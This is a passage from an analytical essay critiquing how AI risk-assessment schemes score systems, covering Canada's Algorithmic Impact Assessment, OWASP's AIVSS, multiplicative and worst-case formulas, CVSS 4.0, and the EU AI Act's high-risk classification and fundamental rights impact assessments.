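| 127–149 | 4 | 3 |

The deduction never lowers a system by more than one level, but because it is a percentage, it takes the most points from the riskiest systems. It would move 23 of the 43 possible raw scores at Level 4 down a level, compared with 7 of the 42 at Level 2. The benefits system with the secret algorithm would fall from 95 points to about 81 and return to Level 2.

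Mitigation measures don't have to address whatever made the score high. Measures other than consultation are worth 67 of the 77 points, so a department can reach 62 without consulting anyone. PSPC's raw score fell from 54 to 46 even though it answered "no" when asked whether people would have a way to challenge decisions and whether identifying details would be removed from personal information. It earned many of its points for record-keeping, including two for an audit trail of the system's recommendations and two for a log of changes to the model. These records help investigators find out what went wrong, but they are much less help to someone who has lost an income that a later correction can't replace.

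The 15% deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early, and they can't earn it with two or three easy measures because the 80% threshold lets them miss at most 15 of the 77 points. But a safeguard's value depends on the danger. A way to appeal helps a great deal when errors are common and reversible but very little when the harm is immediate and permanent, and the rule gives the same deduction in both cases.

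### When the department doesn't know

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for the risk questions, where an unknown risk gets the lowest score.

The effect could be large. In the 2025 wording, eight impact questions on matters such as reversibility, duration, health and economic interests have four grades of severity. If the grades score from one to four, a department that knew none of the answers would enter 8 points when the correct total could be as high as 32. A system scored at 40 points, which puts it at Level 1, might belong at Level 2 with 64.

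In the 2025 wording, a few questions offer "unsure" or "unknown" as an answer and require an explanation. For example, a department can say it is unsure whether its training data is biased, which at least puts the uncertainty on the public record. But the questions about severity don't offer this option.

Peer review might catch some of these errors. Under the Government of Canada's guide, reviewers should first check the answers against the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has resolved them. Checking the answers can't correct a total that is misleading even though every answer is right. Peer review also starts only at Level 2, so reviewers will never see a system that is at Level 1 because its department didn't know enough.

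### Why the government chose a score

In 2018, before the directive took effect, Noel Corriveau, a lawyer advising the secretariat on AI, described the plans in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The designers wanted an electronic survey instead of the usual long written reports. Everyone would answer the same questions, so researchers and the public could compare systems across government. Departments would see which answers had raised their score and what they could do to lower it.

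The score also matches the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. A department with a harmless system doesn't need the outside experts and senior approval that it would need if every system had to meet the same standard. Dawn Hall, who works on the tool at the secretariat, gave this reason for the score in an interview with Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*.

These are good reasons to have a standard form with levels, but the level doesn't have to come from one total. Corriveau described plans in which each answer would add or remove risk in five separate categories, including impact on people, system complexity and procedural fairness. Corriveau called scoring the team's greatest challenge and said the team had tried two methods and found neither optimal. Keeping the categories separate would have made it easier to see when a low score in one was hiding a high score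 in another.

According to Kaye, the secretariat sets each question's points by judging how significant the question is compared with the others. The form is therefore one of Dawes's improper linear models, and even if it ranks systems well, its cut-offs may be in the wrong place.

Kaye compares the Canadian form with two similar tools, an ethics self-assessment from the government of Dubai and a framework from Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. All three turn an organisation's answers about its own system into a rating. Kaye warns that such ratings can create new risks when people misinterpret them, especially if the guidance is limited.

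### How revisions change the meaning of a point

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version of the form, had around 57 questions. Version 0.10.0, titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had around 80, and the form now has 106.

Some of the growth came from reviews of the directive. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found that departments didn't have to justify using automation, and recommended adding questions about the departments' reasons. Many of the answers are free text, which earns no points but which the public can examine.

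In version 0.10.0, having someone accountable for the system earned two mitigation points, and controlling access to it earned one. The 2025 revision moved both questions into the system area, which counts towards risk. A missing safeguard there can presumably raise the score directly, whereas a missing mitigation point affects the score only if it takes the department below the 80% threshold. The revision also added questions about which groups would suffer most and about the harm of being wrongly overlooked. It dropped a yes/no question about whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, the form's nearest equivalent to an overall judgement.

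Each new question also makes the existing ones count for less, because the level depends on the percentage of available points. A system with 86 of the 169 points scores 51%, which puts it at Level 3. If the secretariat adds a four-point question about a danger that this system doesn't pose, the unchanged system will have 86 of 173 points, or just under 50%, and drop to Level 2.

Two employment insurance projects suggest how much the scale has already changed. Employment and Social Development Canada assessed one at 27 points and Level 2, while the recalculation model described at the start had 30 points and was at Level 1. If both versions of the form used today's percentages, the first must have had fewer than 108 points available and the second at least 118. Out of the 169 points available today, both totals would be at Level 1. But a longer form might also add points for risks the earlier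 one did not cover, so each project's current level can't be known without filling in the form again.

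## AI risk formulas that multiply, amplify or take the worst case

Canada's form adds points. Several newer schemes for scoring AI risk are meant to do more than add. Their designers describe force multipliers, synergy and amplification, or they keep only the worst result. A reader can check such a formula by raising two factors separately and then together. If the second factor adds more to the score when the first is already high, the formula treats the factors as making each other worse. In some of these formulas, the second factor adds less.

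### OWASP's force multipliers

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a system called AIVSS for scoring security flaws in AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out using other software. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with the flaw's score under CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. The assessor then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors: freedom to act without approval, power of its tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, long-term memory, ability to switch identities, work with other agents and ability to modify itself.

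If B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings, then

uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

T depends on how far attackers have got. It is 1 if they are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working method exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. T defaults to 0.97 and M to 1.

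If the flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and the assessor uses the defaults, each fully present factor adds 5 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.485 points, so any three of them bring the score to 6.5, which is Medium. An agent that runs powerful tools without approval on plain-language instructions therefore gets the same score as one with a long memory, unpredictable answers and untraceable reasoning. The tenth factor adds as much as the first, so the ten factors do not interact in this formula.

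OWASP illustrates amplification with a flaw that lets an attacker query a database and has a CVSS score of 8.0. It considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor by itself. In the agent, OWASP says the score should rise from High to Critical, which starts at 9.0. The table applies the formula to that flaw in two invented agents.

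| Agent | Factors fully present | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval, has powerful tools, takes plain-language instructions | 3 | 8.6 | High |
| Needs approval for every action and has read-only tools, but is unpredictable and opaque, remembers past sessions, switches identities and works with many other agents | 5 | 9.0 | Critical |

A real agent like the one in the example would probably score on other factors too, and would then reach Critical. But it would get there by collecting five points from anywhere on the list. OWASP does publish a table of which factors matter most for each type of attack. For tool misuse, it lists autonomy, tools and natural language. Assessors can use the table to decide what to fix, but it doesn't affect the score.

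The formula does contain an interaction, between the flaw and the agent. With the default values it can be rewritten as

10 − AIVSS = (10 − B) × (1 − 0.097F)

The formula multiplies the gap between the flaw's score and 10, so the uplift from the agent's abilities shrinks as the flaw gets worse. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker slowly steers a long-running assistant towards wrong answers. The flaw scores 2.1, the ten ratings add up to 6.5, and the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, for a final score of 7.1. In another, an attacker gets an agent to infect a company's internal systems. The flaw scores 9.4 and the ratings add up to 9, but the uplift is only 0.52. A factor with a full rating adds 0.77 points in the first case and 0.06 in the second. If agents really multiply the damage from a flaw, the more severe flaw should gain more.

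The best defence of the formula is that a scale ending at 10 has to compress differences in harm near the top. OWASP warns that a one-point step represents different amounts of harm at different points on the scale. If harm were inversely proportional to the distance from 10, ratings totalling 6.5 would multiply the harm of every flaw by 2.7, which would be a true force multiplier. But OWASP gives no such conversion. It tells users to treat scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, so the uplift doesn't change how users should treat a flaw that is already Critical.

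The uplift also makes cases harder to tell apart. By CVSS score alone, OWASP's ten worked examples include three Critical flaws, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. Only one pair changes order in the ranking, and both end up Critical. All ten examples involve agents with high ratings, so a more varied set might show more changes in ranking.

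Safeguards have a much larger effect than any of the ten factors. Since M multiplies the whole score, an agent with strong safeguards can never score above 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium. In one example, an agent that wrongly shuts down a city's water supply scores 9.2 with weak safeguards and would score 6.1 with strong ones. OWASP counts safeguards as strong only if someone has validated them and they work under real conditions. When there is no evidence, it assumes the worst, which is safer than the Canadian rule of giving unknown risks the lowest score. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional figure that the designers agreed on and still have to test against experience.

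Elsewhere in the same document, OWASP tells assessors to consider how combinations of agents, tools, policies and workflows might create risks that none of them poses alone, but the formula has no term for these combined risks.

### Multiplying safety instead of danger

The same algebra appears in a formula that its designers recommend specifically for risks that reinforce each other. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a severity score for AI incidents that threaten democracy. Assessors rate an incident from 0 to 1 on its impact, how easily someone could exploit it, how easily it could be repeated, and how many people it reaches. They can then take a weighted average, or use

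score = 1 − (1 − I)^a × (1 − E)^b × (1 − R)^c × (1 − X)^d

where the letters in brackets are the four ratings and the exponents are their weights, which add up to 1. Sahoo and Chhawacharia call this version superadditive, meaning that factors together count for more than the sum of their separate effects. The table tests that with equal weights, raising one rating after another from 0 to 0.8.

| Ratings at 0.8 | Weighted average | Multiplied version | Added by the latest rating |
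|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Three | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Four | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Each new rating adds less than the one before, so the formula is subadditive. The label may come from a different property, which is that the multiplied version never falls below the weighted average.

Formulas of this shape are properly used to combine independent routes to the same harm. If two unrelated flaws each have an 80% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. The second flaw adds only 16 percentage points because the first would usually have caused a leak anyway. But impact and reach are not separate routes to harm, because a harmful system has to reach people to hurt them. Under this formula, an incident with the maximum impact and a rating of zero for everything else, including the number of people reached,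 gets the maximum score of 1.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia also describe a more flexible model with a separate term for every pair of risks, so it can represent risks that strengthen or weaken each other. They would estimate the size of each effect from past incidents. With their seven categories of risk, the model has 35 terms and 36 numbers to estimate. By Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 or 20 cases per measure, 35 terms would need more than 500 cases. They plan to check the framework against documented failures and name three, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

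A public dashboard of AI safety results uses the same multiplied formula in another form. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, combine a model's safety score s, where 100 is best, with a measure of its capability c:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Users choose the weight w with a slider. The formula is based on the reasonable idea that a model willing to help with a cyberattack is more dangerous if it is good at cyberattacks. This suggests that extra capability should matter most in an unsafe model, but when w is 0.5, the formula makes it matter least there.

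| Model | Score at capability 20 | Score at capability 60 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (s = 90) | 84.9 | 60.0 | 24.9 |
| Unsafe (s = 30) | 49.0 | 34.6 | 14.4 |

Both models lose 29% of their score, but the safe one loses more points because its score was higher to begin with. Multiplying danger by capability would reverse this. If risk is (100 − s) × c ÷ 100, the same increase in capability raises the safe model's risk from 2 to 6 and the unsafe model's from 14 to 42. Emmerson and colleagues offer the slider to show users how much the results depend on an assumption, and do not present any setting as an estimate of harm. But a user who moves it is testing a different assumption from the one they probably have in mind.

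### Naming the dangerous combinations

One scheme does multiply the danger. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes an open-source tool for governing AI agents, whose name stands for Know Your Agents. It starts with an ordinary sum, in which, for example, each tool that can change data adds 4 points and a lack of human oversight adds 30. It then looks for particular combinations and multiplies the sum A by a number for each one it finds:

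score = min(100, A × min(2, m₁ × m₂ × …))

The tool comes with ten combinations. Together, their multipliers can at most double the sum, and the final score cannot exceed 100. An agent that can run code and also takes input from users gets a multiplier of 1.5, because an attacker might use that input to run their own code. An agent that comes from an online marketplace and passes work to three or more other agents gets 1.2.

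Like an extra question about a combination, this works only for combinations someone has identified in advance. An organisation can add its own combinations, and each one's name appears next to the score, so a reviewer can see why the score went up.

Quadri scored six invented agents with and without the multipliers. Scores from 30 to 59 are Medium, 60 to 84 are High, and 85 or more are Critical.

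| Invented agent | Sum | Multiplier | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code and takes user input, with human oversight | 63 | 1.5 | 94 | High, then Critical |
| Delegates to an untrusted chain of agents, with human oversight | 57 | 1.2 | 68 | Medium, then High |
| Self-hosted model with personal data, with human oversight | 64 | 1.2 | 77 | High |
| Changes data in a live system without oversight | 86 | 1.3 | 100 | Critical |
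| Highly autonomous agent with several risky combinations | 100 | 1.95 | 100 | Critical |
| Harmless read-only agent | 34 | 1 | 34 | Medium |

Two of the six invented agents changed level. Quadri concludes that the multipliers matter most for agents in the middle of the range, since the worst ones are Critical without them. This follows from the scale having a maximum. The test cannot show whether the new levels are more accurate than the old ones, because invented agents have no record of harm to check them against. Quadri, who works for the company behind the tool, set the default weights using published guidance, the tool's own attack tests and expert judgment, and does not claim that they are the best ones. The weights have not yet been adjusted to data from real use. Controlled tests of AI agents, described later, give better evidence on whether such risks combine.

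Whether a combination changes the level also depends on points unrelated to it. A multiplier of 1.2 leaves the third agent at High but would have raised it to Critical if its sum had been 71 instead of 64. The extra seven points could have come from anything, such as two more tools that can change data. The multiplier applies to the whole sum, so running code on user input adds 20 points to an agent with 40 and about 31 to an agent with 63. Adding a fixed number of points for each combination would avoid this, although a multiplier makes sense if the agent's other features would make an attack through that combination more damaging.

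The tool rejects any multiplier below 1. This stops an organisation from inventing combinations that lower its scores, but it also prevents the tool from representing a safeguard that works especially well against one danger. Evidence of audits and tests can only subtract a fixed number of points.

For some groups of factors, KYA counts only the highest value. An agent that handles medical records, confidential files and internal documents gets points only for the medical records. Quadri reasons that the most sensitive data already makes the agent high-stakes, and that counting the others would count the same problem again. KYA does add points for each ability such as running code or controlling a computer's command line, because having both is worse than having one. Choosing a rule for each group is more careful than using one rule throughout. But the highest-value rule would miss the risk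 from two harmless-looking datasets that identify people when linked, unless a named combination covered it.

Naming each adjustment should also let outsiders check the arithmetic, which is useful in one of the worked examples. Quadri lists points totaling 68 for an agent that reviews loans, and the multiplier is 1.25. The result should be 85, the lowest Critical score, but the example gives the agent 77, which is High. Deductions that the example omits might explain the difference.

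### Likelihood times severity

The most familiar multiplicative risk formula multiplies how likely a harm is by how bad it would be. With real quantities, this gives the expected harm. For example, a 1% chance of wrongly cutting off each of 1,000 claimants gives an expected 10 wrongful cut-offs. Doubling the number of people at risk adds 10 expected cut-offs at a 1% chance but 100 at a 10% chance, so each factor strengthens the other's effect, an interaction that a sum misses.

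Most assessors, though, multiply ratings that only give a rank order. If each step on four-step likelihood and severity scales stands for a tenfold increase, a hazard with likelihood 4 and severity 1 scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a hazard rated 2 on both. But the first is ten times worse, because its ratings add up to five tenfold steps and the second's add up to four. Ratings on scales like these are logarithms, so adding them ranks the hazards correctly and multiplying them does not.

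Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, where each cell has a risk level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. The matrix gives all hazards in a cell the same level, even if they differ greatly. It can also rank hazards in the wrong order, and Cox found that this problem is worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

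A two-by-two grid is enough to show this. Both scales run from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5, and the grid rates a hazard Medium if one value is high and Low if neither is.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix level | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

B is worse but gets the lower level. If every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, as they do here, the matrix ranks every Medium hazard above every Low one and is wrong each time, so choosing at random would do better. AI risks may often follow this pattern, with frequent minor errors and rare disasters, although nobody can be sure how rare the disasters are.

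*CORTEX*, the scheme that combines six parts into one weighted sum, uses a curve on the product of likelihood and impact. With the constant that matches its published scores, the curve is

U = 1 − e^(−0.12 × L × I)

where L is likelihood from 0 to 5 and I is impact from 1 to 5. According to *CORTEX*, the curve makes combinations of high likelihood and high impact escalate disproportionately. The following table raises one rating and then both.

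| Ratings raised from | U at the start | One rating raised | Both raised | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.113 | 0.213 | 0.381 | +0.068 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.381 | 0.617 | 0.853 | 0.000 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.660 | 0.835 | 0.950 | −0.059 |

Likelihood and impact strengthen each other's effect when both are low, don't interact in the middle of the curve, and weaken each other's effect near the top, where the curve flattens as it approaches 1. As a result, the score doesn't escalate in the cases where the designers most wanted it to.

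The rest of the formula weakens the product further. U has a weight of 0.35 in the final sum, and the other 0.65 goes to the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, the technical exposure, the system's reach and the risk that remains after safeguards. For a general-purpose chatbot, these five parts add 0.438 to the score of every hazard. Two of the 29 hazards have a likelihood of zero and still get 0.438, while the highest score is 0.770. For facial recognition in public places, the five parts add 0.595, so a hazard with zero likelihood gets the same score as a chatbot hazard with a likelihood of 1 and the highest possible impact.

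Multiplying all six parts would create another problem. Likelihood in *CORTEX* depends on how often a type of failure appears in a public database of AI incidents. The two hazards with a likelihood of zero had two and three recorded incidents, so they are possible but rare or rarely reported. Multiplication would give both a risk score of zero.

*CORTEX* also runs the formula 10,000 times with slightly different inputs, to show how uncertain each score is and to capture rare, extreme outcomes. It varies likelihood by up to 10% in either direction, so the two least reported hazards, which have a likelihood of zero, stay at zero in every run. The simulation therefore doesn't cover the possibility that they are more likely than they look. Because every run uses the same formula, the simulation also can't reveal an interaction that the formula leaves out.

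There is a sounder way to multiply. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow from the methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors describe a chain of events that ends in harm and estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

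Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 10% and 20% gives 1%. The condition after each "if" lets the assessor include interactions. If an agent's access to a power grid makes misuse far more damaging, the assessor raises the last probability for agents with that access. The arithmetic is then correct, but the probabilities are hard to estimate for new kinds of AI because there is little past data. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for estimates in broad bands that differ by factors of ten, with a written record of the reasons.

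### Keeping the worst result

Assessors using this method rate the severity and likelihood of each scenario, or chain of events, then look up the two ratings in a matrix to get a risk level from 0 to 9. The system's overall level is the highest that any scenario received, so one scenario at level 9 puts the whole system at 9. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that mild scenarios could not dilute a severe one.

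A maximum does not represent interactions, however. One scenario at level 6 gives the same result as 20 scenarios at level 6, even if they could all happen at once. The method deals with combinations at an earlier stage. In its more thorough versions, assessors check whether pairs of the system's features could create or worsen a danger together, and write a new scenario if so. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system, which together could allow attacks that no two of them would. For groups of three or more features, they suggest starting from known or imagined threats, since there are too many groups to check them all.

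The maximum also tends to rise as assessors consider more scenarios. If each scenario has a 10% chance of getting level 8 by mistake, an assessment with 20 independent scenarios has an 88% chance of at least one false 8. When team members still disagree after discussion, the method keeps their highest estimate, which also pushes the result up. This caution is reasonable for deciding whether a system needs more checks, but it makes the level a poor way to compare a system that experts studied for months with one they studied for a day. The method's report includes a count of scenarios at each severity and likelihood, which helps a careful reader see the difference. The tool was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, so there was no record of how its levels compared with later harm.

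The public safety dashboard also offers a worst-case view. Emmerson and colleagues gave 18 models 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. They presented each item in four altered forms, such as a paraphrase or a request to reconsider, and inside a realistic work scenario with documents and pressure to finish a task. The average view uses all the results, while the worst-case view averages only each item's lowest score.

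Every model scored 14.8 to 36.6 points lower out of 100 in the worst-case view, and the order of the models changed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72.4, but their worst-case scores were 35.8 and 50.3. Someone comparing only the averages would have missed a large difference in how often at least one version of a request got an unsafe answer.

Some of these falls may reflect interactions, in which a request becomes dangerous only with a certain wording or setting, but chance also lowers a minimum. A model that gave an unsafe answer 10% of the time, regardless of wording, would average 90. Over five versions of an item, it would have a 41% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer, so its worst-case score would be about 59, a fall of 31 points without any interaction. Repeating each version several times would separate the two explanations.

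Some of the altered items may also test a different harm from the originals. A human rater compared 96 of them with the originals and found that 83% tested the same harm, but only 67% of the items about manipulation did. Under worst-case scoring, one faulty version can determine an item's score.

Despite its name, this view lets good results offset bad ones, because it averages across items. Each risk category has about 300 items on average, so a complete failure on one item would lower a model's category score by only about a third of a point, even if that item were a request for help with a biological weapon.

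### Ranking whole combinations

The CVSS scores that AIVSS starts from come from a method with no such formula at its centre. Earlier versions of CVSS did use an equation. In version 3.1, the part for damage was

1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

where the letters stand for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a High rating counted as 0.56. One High rating gave 0.56, two gave 0.81 and three gave 0.91. This is the same subadditive shape as in *The Last Vote*, and further constants then turned the result into a score.

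In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the maintainers had never justified the equation or its constants, and that it did arithmetic on ratings such as Low and High, which only give an order. For version 4.0, released in 2023, FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, sorted about 15 million possible sets of answers into 270 groups of similar severity and asked security experts to compare examples from different groups. It used their comparisons to rank the groups and gave each group a score consistent with that ranking. Small adjustments separate the cases within a group.

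A ranking of groups can represent any interaction that the experts recognise and the groups distinguish. For instance, the top grade for ease of access requires that an attacker can strike over a network, without an account, and without any action by a user. A flaw that lacks one or two of these three conditions drops to the middle grade. In OWASP's examples, one agent is open to the internet but needs a user to do something, while another sits on an internal network and requires a basic account but no user action. Both get the middle grade for access, have the same answers about damage, and score 9.4.

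Organising the comparisons takes a lot of work, and this approach works only if the questions sort into a manageable number of groups. Ten agent factors with three possible ratings each have 59,049 combinations, too many to compare one by one, though experts could group them as they did for CVSS. The resulting order is still a matter of opinion, because experts judged which flaws seemed more severe and FIRST did not fit the scores to the damage that flaws had caused.

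## Assessment templates that use rules or reasoned judgment instead of a total

CVSS 4.0 still produces a numerical score, but many AI assessments don't. Some classify systems with yes/no rules, and others rely on assessors' reasoned judgment. Compensation is less of a problem without points, because several mild answers can't automatically cancel out a serious one. Interactions remain a problem, because someone still has to write the dangerous combination into a rule or notice it when making the judgment.

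### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices and places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its purpose appears on a list in Annex III. The list covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, border control and public benefits. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, compares the system's intended purpose with the list and does not have to measure how dangerous the system is.

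A listed system can still avoid the high-risk class on any one of four grounds in *Article 6*, which the European Commission publishes online. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions (but not replace or influence them without proper human review), or prepare for an assessment. However, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health or reliability.

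| On the list? | Meets a ground for exemption? | Profiles people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Not high-risk by this route |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | High-risk |
| Yes | Yes | No | Exempt |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | High-risk |

Profiling changes the result only if the system is on the list and meets a ground for exemption, so the three factors interact. Profiling also overrides the exemption, and a provider can't offset it with excellent security, public source code or a small number of users.

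Addition could produce the same results as the EU rule. Suppose a system gets 5 points for being on the list, 4 for profiling people and 1 for each of the four exemption grounds it fails to meet, with a cut-off of 9. A listed system that profiles people always reaches 9. Without profiling, it reaches 9 only if it meets none of the grounds, and an unlisted system can't score more than 8. The EU rule therefore differs from Canada's form more in which facts it counts than in its arithmetic. EU lawmakers chose a few decisive facts, whereas the Canadian form adds up the answers to 65 questions.

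The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example of the override. An employer uses software to look for hiring decisions that depart from past patterns, a use that could qualify for an exemption. But the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, which is profiling.

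The rule can be too strict or too lenient. Profiling triggers the override even if the profile has little effect on anyone. The draft guidelines also treat a system that meets one ground as not posing a significant risk, even if some risks remain, without separately testing how dangerous it is. Providers have to interpret the grounds narrowly, and a system that materially influences decisions should not qualify. But a system whose use is not on the list avoids this route, however many risk factors it combines, until the Commission adds that use.

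Canada's employment insurance model, which can lead to claims being closed without an officer looking at them, was rated at the lowest level on Canada's form. In the EU it would probably be high-risk, because the EU's high-risk list includes decisions about essential public benefits and the model does more than prepare a file. The department judged the economic effects to be slight. The EU rule would create unnecessary work if that judgment was right, but would have protected claimants if it was wrong.

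### Assessing the parts of a system together

The draft guidelines do require providers to assess some AI systems together. If several systems form a larger one, and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the provider must classify them as a single system. For example, a benefits agency might use one tool to sort documents, another to summarise each file and a third to flag missing evidence. Each could be exempt by itself, but if together they materially influence the decision on a claim, none of them is exempt. The same principle applies to AI agents that work together. Tools that are separable and don't feed into the decision can stay exempt.

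This stops providers from splitting up a system to avoid the rules. It covers combinations of software but not combinations of circumstances, such as out-of-date records combined with no officer to review decisions.

According to the European Commission, a provider can't make a system listed in the Act low-risk just by requiring human involvement. Instead, organisations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, must meet several duties at once. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) lists these duties, which include using relevant and representative input data and having competent, trained staff oversee the system. An agency that complied with both would avoid the dangerous combination without anyone having to measure it. If it failed at one, the other would still give claimants some protection.

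These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. For systems already in use before those dates, the duties generally apply only if the design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the same regulation, shows that it added paragraphs to Article 6 about safety components and regulated products but did not change the exemption or the profiling rule.

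### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A system's classification determines which duties apply. Article 27 requires some deployers to write a reasoned assessment of how a high-risk system could affect people's rights. This requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it if something relevant changes.

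RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the amended article, lists six required elements. The right-hand column below shows how the invented benefits agency might respond.

| Required element | Possible response |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | Software checks claims and suspends payments |
| For how long and how often | Every month for three years |
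| Who is likely to be affected | 40,000 claimants, many of them with no savings |
| Specific risks of harm to those people | Wrongful suspension because records are out of date |
| How human oversight will work | An officer reviews one suspension in 50 |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs | Handle complaints within eight weeks and repay lost benefits |

According to the responses, the records are unreliable, officers will miss most of the mistakes, and claimants without savings can't wait eight weeks for money. These facts are dangerous in combination, but each is in a different row, and no element requires the agency to connect them. A careful assessor could do so under "specific risks of harm", but it is possible to fill in all six rows without noticing the combination.

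Article 27 has no scale, cut-off or verdict. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, and the system remains high-risk regardless of the results. Unlike a low total in Canada, a missed interaction therefore can't reduce the agency's duties, but it can leave the agency without a plan for the harm.

The 2026 amendment may make connections harder to see. Many deployers already have to write a data protection impact assessment, and they can now refer to sections of it instead of repeating them. The problem with the records could then end up in one document and the shortage of reviewers in another.

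The EU's AI Office must also produce an official questionnaire. The European Commission was still collecting comments on a draft in November 2026, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questionnaire could cover much of the gap with one extra question asking which of the listed risks would be more likely or more serious if another one also occurred.

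### Keeping rights separate

Other European templates rate each right but don't add up the ratings. Mantelero (2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note that is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors choose one of four levels for likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free tool that Rijo (2026) says rates four risk indicators for each right affected, in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

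Rating each right separately prevents a system that badly damages equality from improving its result by being harmless to privacy. But separate ratings don't capture interactions between rights unless the assessor accounts for those interactions when rating. For example, losing income from a benefit and facing a poor appeals process each make the other more harmful, but an assessor who considers social assistance and the right to a remedy one at a time might rate both as moderate.

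Researchers at Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. It relies on discussion among a team that includes lawyers, data specialists and the people responsible for the policy. The team works through four parts, which cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and methods it will use, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake.

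In the last part, the team considers how seriously the algorithm would interfere with a right, then whether it would achieve its aim, whether a less harmful method would work, and whether the benefits justify the interference. Lawyers call this proportionality analysis. It limits how far a good answer to one question can offset a bad answer to another, because a team can't justify an ineffective algorithm by pointing out that it interferes with rights only slightly.

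The template has no separate part for combinations of risks. Data quality comes up in the second part and the role of staff in the third, so the team has to connect the two itself. It is most likely to do so if the people who know about each problem discuss them together. A data specialist may know that the records are old without knowing that the agency has cut its review team.

HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2024, is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first collect risk factors from the system's intended use, design, development and deployment. They consult the people it may affect, judge the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of possible harms, and plan how to reduce them. Here too, none of the main stages is specifically about interactions. Assessors could most naturally look for them in the first stage,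 which brings technical and social risk factors together before anyone rates a particular harm.

### Starting from a scenario

Ferrigno and colleagues propose centring the assessment on scenarios in which risk factors interact, using a model adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. They object that the AI Act classifies systems by intended use, which can settle the balance between rights and other interests before anyone has looked at the circumstances. The result can be too strict or too lenient.

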